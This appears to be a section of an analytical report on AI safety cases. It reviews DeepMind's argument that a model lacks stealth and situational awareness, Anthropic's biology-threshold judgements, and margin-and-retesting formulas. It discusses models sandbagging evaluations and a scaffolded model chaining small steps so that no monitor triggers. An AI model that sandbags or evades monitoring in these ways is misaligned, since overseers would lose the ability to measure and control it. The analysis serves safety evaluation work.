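Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence for the second premise. They reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios but published no figures, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. Instead, they graded the support for each claim on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, with three questions in mind:

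1. Do the proxy tasks fit the ability they are meant to measure?
2. Did the model clearly perform poorly on them?
3. Does the poor performance transfer, so that it shows the model would lack the ability in deployment?

| Ability | The model does not reliably show it in these tests | The model lacks it in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
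| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The argument needs the claims in the last column, so it has only weak support. This doesn't mean the reviewers found signs of a dangerous model. The results count slightly in DeepMind's favour, and two weak confirmations are better than one because the argument holds if the model lacks even one of the two abilities. But the reviewers' main objections apply to both sets of tests. DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and the deployed model might have tools and accumulated information that the tested one lacked. The reviewers also considered the awareness tests narrow and the stealth tests less independent than their number suggested.

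These grades are the judgement of two people, who say that the exercise made them examine the evidence carefully but that its results were "not directly useful". The reviewers argue more broadly that behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify a decision when a mistake could be this harmful. They also want evidence about how the company develops and supervises its models, as regulators require in aviation and medicine.

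The reviewers also call DeepMind's tests thoughtful and commend the company for making them public. They find the case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own possible defeaters, and they attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field. Publishing the argument also let outsiders find the CrowdStrike problem. DeepMind did less well with the defeaters it had found itself, saying that the case would hold in the near future anyway without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

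### Which system, and for how long

The main claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", but the reviewers could not establish exactly what X and Y meant. X might be the weights alone, the weights with a scaffold, or a whole system that includes the people supervising it. Y is "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind also did not specify which tools the model would have, how many copies would run, or how much they could do without approval.

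The reviewers drew their own diagram of a plausible deployment, with eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the person who approves the work, the scaffold, the memory, the tools and the monitors. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

The system's other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A model that knows little about how Google monitors it could learn more from its instructions, its notes from earlier sessions and the code it works on. A scaffold that lets it take many steps could also help it combine file reads and configuration changes into an attack in which no single step would trigger a monitor. Some components, such as access controls, make harm less likely. Without a definition of the system, nobody can tell whether the tests made the model look more or less dangerous than it would be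 in use.

DeepMind expected its case to cover the tested models' immediate successors for four months, but did not tie that period to anything measurable. The reviewers point out that a developer spends those months trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. For example, planning helps a model finish long tasks as well as evade oversight, and understanding what people know and believe helps it hold a conversation as well as deceive. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observation would show that the case no longer holds.

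### Declaring the assumptions

The reviewers had to reconstruct much of what DeepMind took for granted. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators should require developers to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each one, with outside experts checking the justifications. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
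2. A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.
3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, where evaluators have to match what human attackers could think of and do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which is the situation DeepMind's case covers. Such a model might notice a route that people missed or carry out an attack without the skills a human attacker would need.

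Claims about future models need versions of the same three assumptions and four more. Evaluators test for precursor capabilities, lesser skills that should appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous skill requires the precursors and the gap between them is large enough for testers to notice the precursors in time. Evaluators also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and forecast its effect accurately.

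Under the proposal, regulators could halt development if a developer failed to justify its assumptions. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, the rule would presumably stop much of the work on high-risk models at once. A weaker rule that only required developers to list their assumptions would still help outsiders see where an argument might fail. Anthropic moved some way towards this in its August 2026 risk report, where it explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient and acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

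Company reports from 2025 rarely explained why their results implied safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of them. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it inferred from these scores that they could not yet do so. DeepMind's evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro and biological weapons included six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was weaker than Opus, but this doesn't show that Sonnet lacked dangerous capabilities.

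Readers also had little basis for judging the elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas METR had obtained 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain the difference. DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

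### The biology judgement for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic states its claims more clearly in its recent reports. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

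Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that Anthropic used to assess Mythos 5.2. Participants worked with the model on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.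 Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The time saved and the feasibility scores support different conclusions, so Anthropic had to decide which mattered more. It reasonably gave feasibility more weight, because a model that finds papers quickly but can't tell a good idea from a bad one has not replaced an expert. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but asks what higher feasibility score would have put it above. The answer is unclear, because a score of 5 might be enough for a team that can correct the model's mistakes, and 8 might be too low if the missing step is the hardest one.

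The teams also had serious trouble with the software and tools around the model. Anthropic notes that these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability. If they didn't, the low scores are less reassuring, because a well-funded group could fix its tools and get better results from the same weights.

A developer who only compares each model with the previous one may also never notice that a series of modest improvements has added up to a large one. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method would reveal a sudden change in advance. The list of disqualifying weaknesses helps somewhat, because it gives Anthropic a reason to reconsider as soon as a model overcomes them. It would help more if Anthropic also stated how many a model could overcome and still stay below the threshold.

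Besides the CB-2 judgement, Anthropic relies on the biology safeguards in Fable 5.2, the only form in which the public gets the model. Outside testing could provide another check, but METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, not biology. METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

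### Margins and retesting

A developer can make a claim easier to defend by narrowing it, either by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level or by testing again soon. DeepMind does both with its "alert thresholds". If a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the corresponding dangerous level.

Suppose that a model's test score is $s$, that better elicitation could add at most $m$ points, and that new models improve by at most $g$ points a month. If the next test is $T$ months away and the dangerous level is $D$, the developer needs

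$$s + m + gT < D$$

The alert threshold is therefore $D - m - gT$. If the dangerous level $D$ is 50%, the elicitation margin $m$ is 15 points and models improve by up to $g = 5$ points a month, testing every four months ($T = 4$) gives an alert threshold of 15%. Testing every two months raises it to 25%. A model that scores 20% would set off the alert under the first schedule but not under the second. More frequent testing lets the developer use a smaller total margin and avoid restricting models that are still far from dangerous.

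The argument's weak point is $g$. If models improve by 10 points a month instead of 5, a model that scored 14% could have a successor at 69% four months later, far above the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict how large the gap between a precursor and a dangerous capability will be, or whether there will be a gap at all. The two capabilities might appear together because they depend on the same underlying improvement. A record of accurate forecasts would help, but there may be few model generations in which to build one before the dangerous capability arrives.

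A fixed schedule is therefore not enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers also reassess a safety case when they update the model, see a jump in its capabilities, deploy it more widely or learn of a new threat. They want each case to specify the model version, deployment and capability levels beyond which it no longer holds. They also want developers to use unusual behaviour and near misses in real use to update the case.

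Full outside reviews may be too slow to repeat for every model. The review of DeepMind's case took three months, and Anthropic published three system cards between September 1 and November 9, 2026. But some parts of a safety case stay the same from one model to the next. Whether severe harm requires stealth depends mainly on the company's oversight and on what the model has access to, so reviewers could examine that premise once and return to it when the deployment changes. The claim that a model lacks stealth still needs new evidence for every model.
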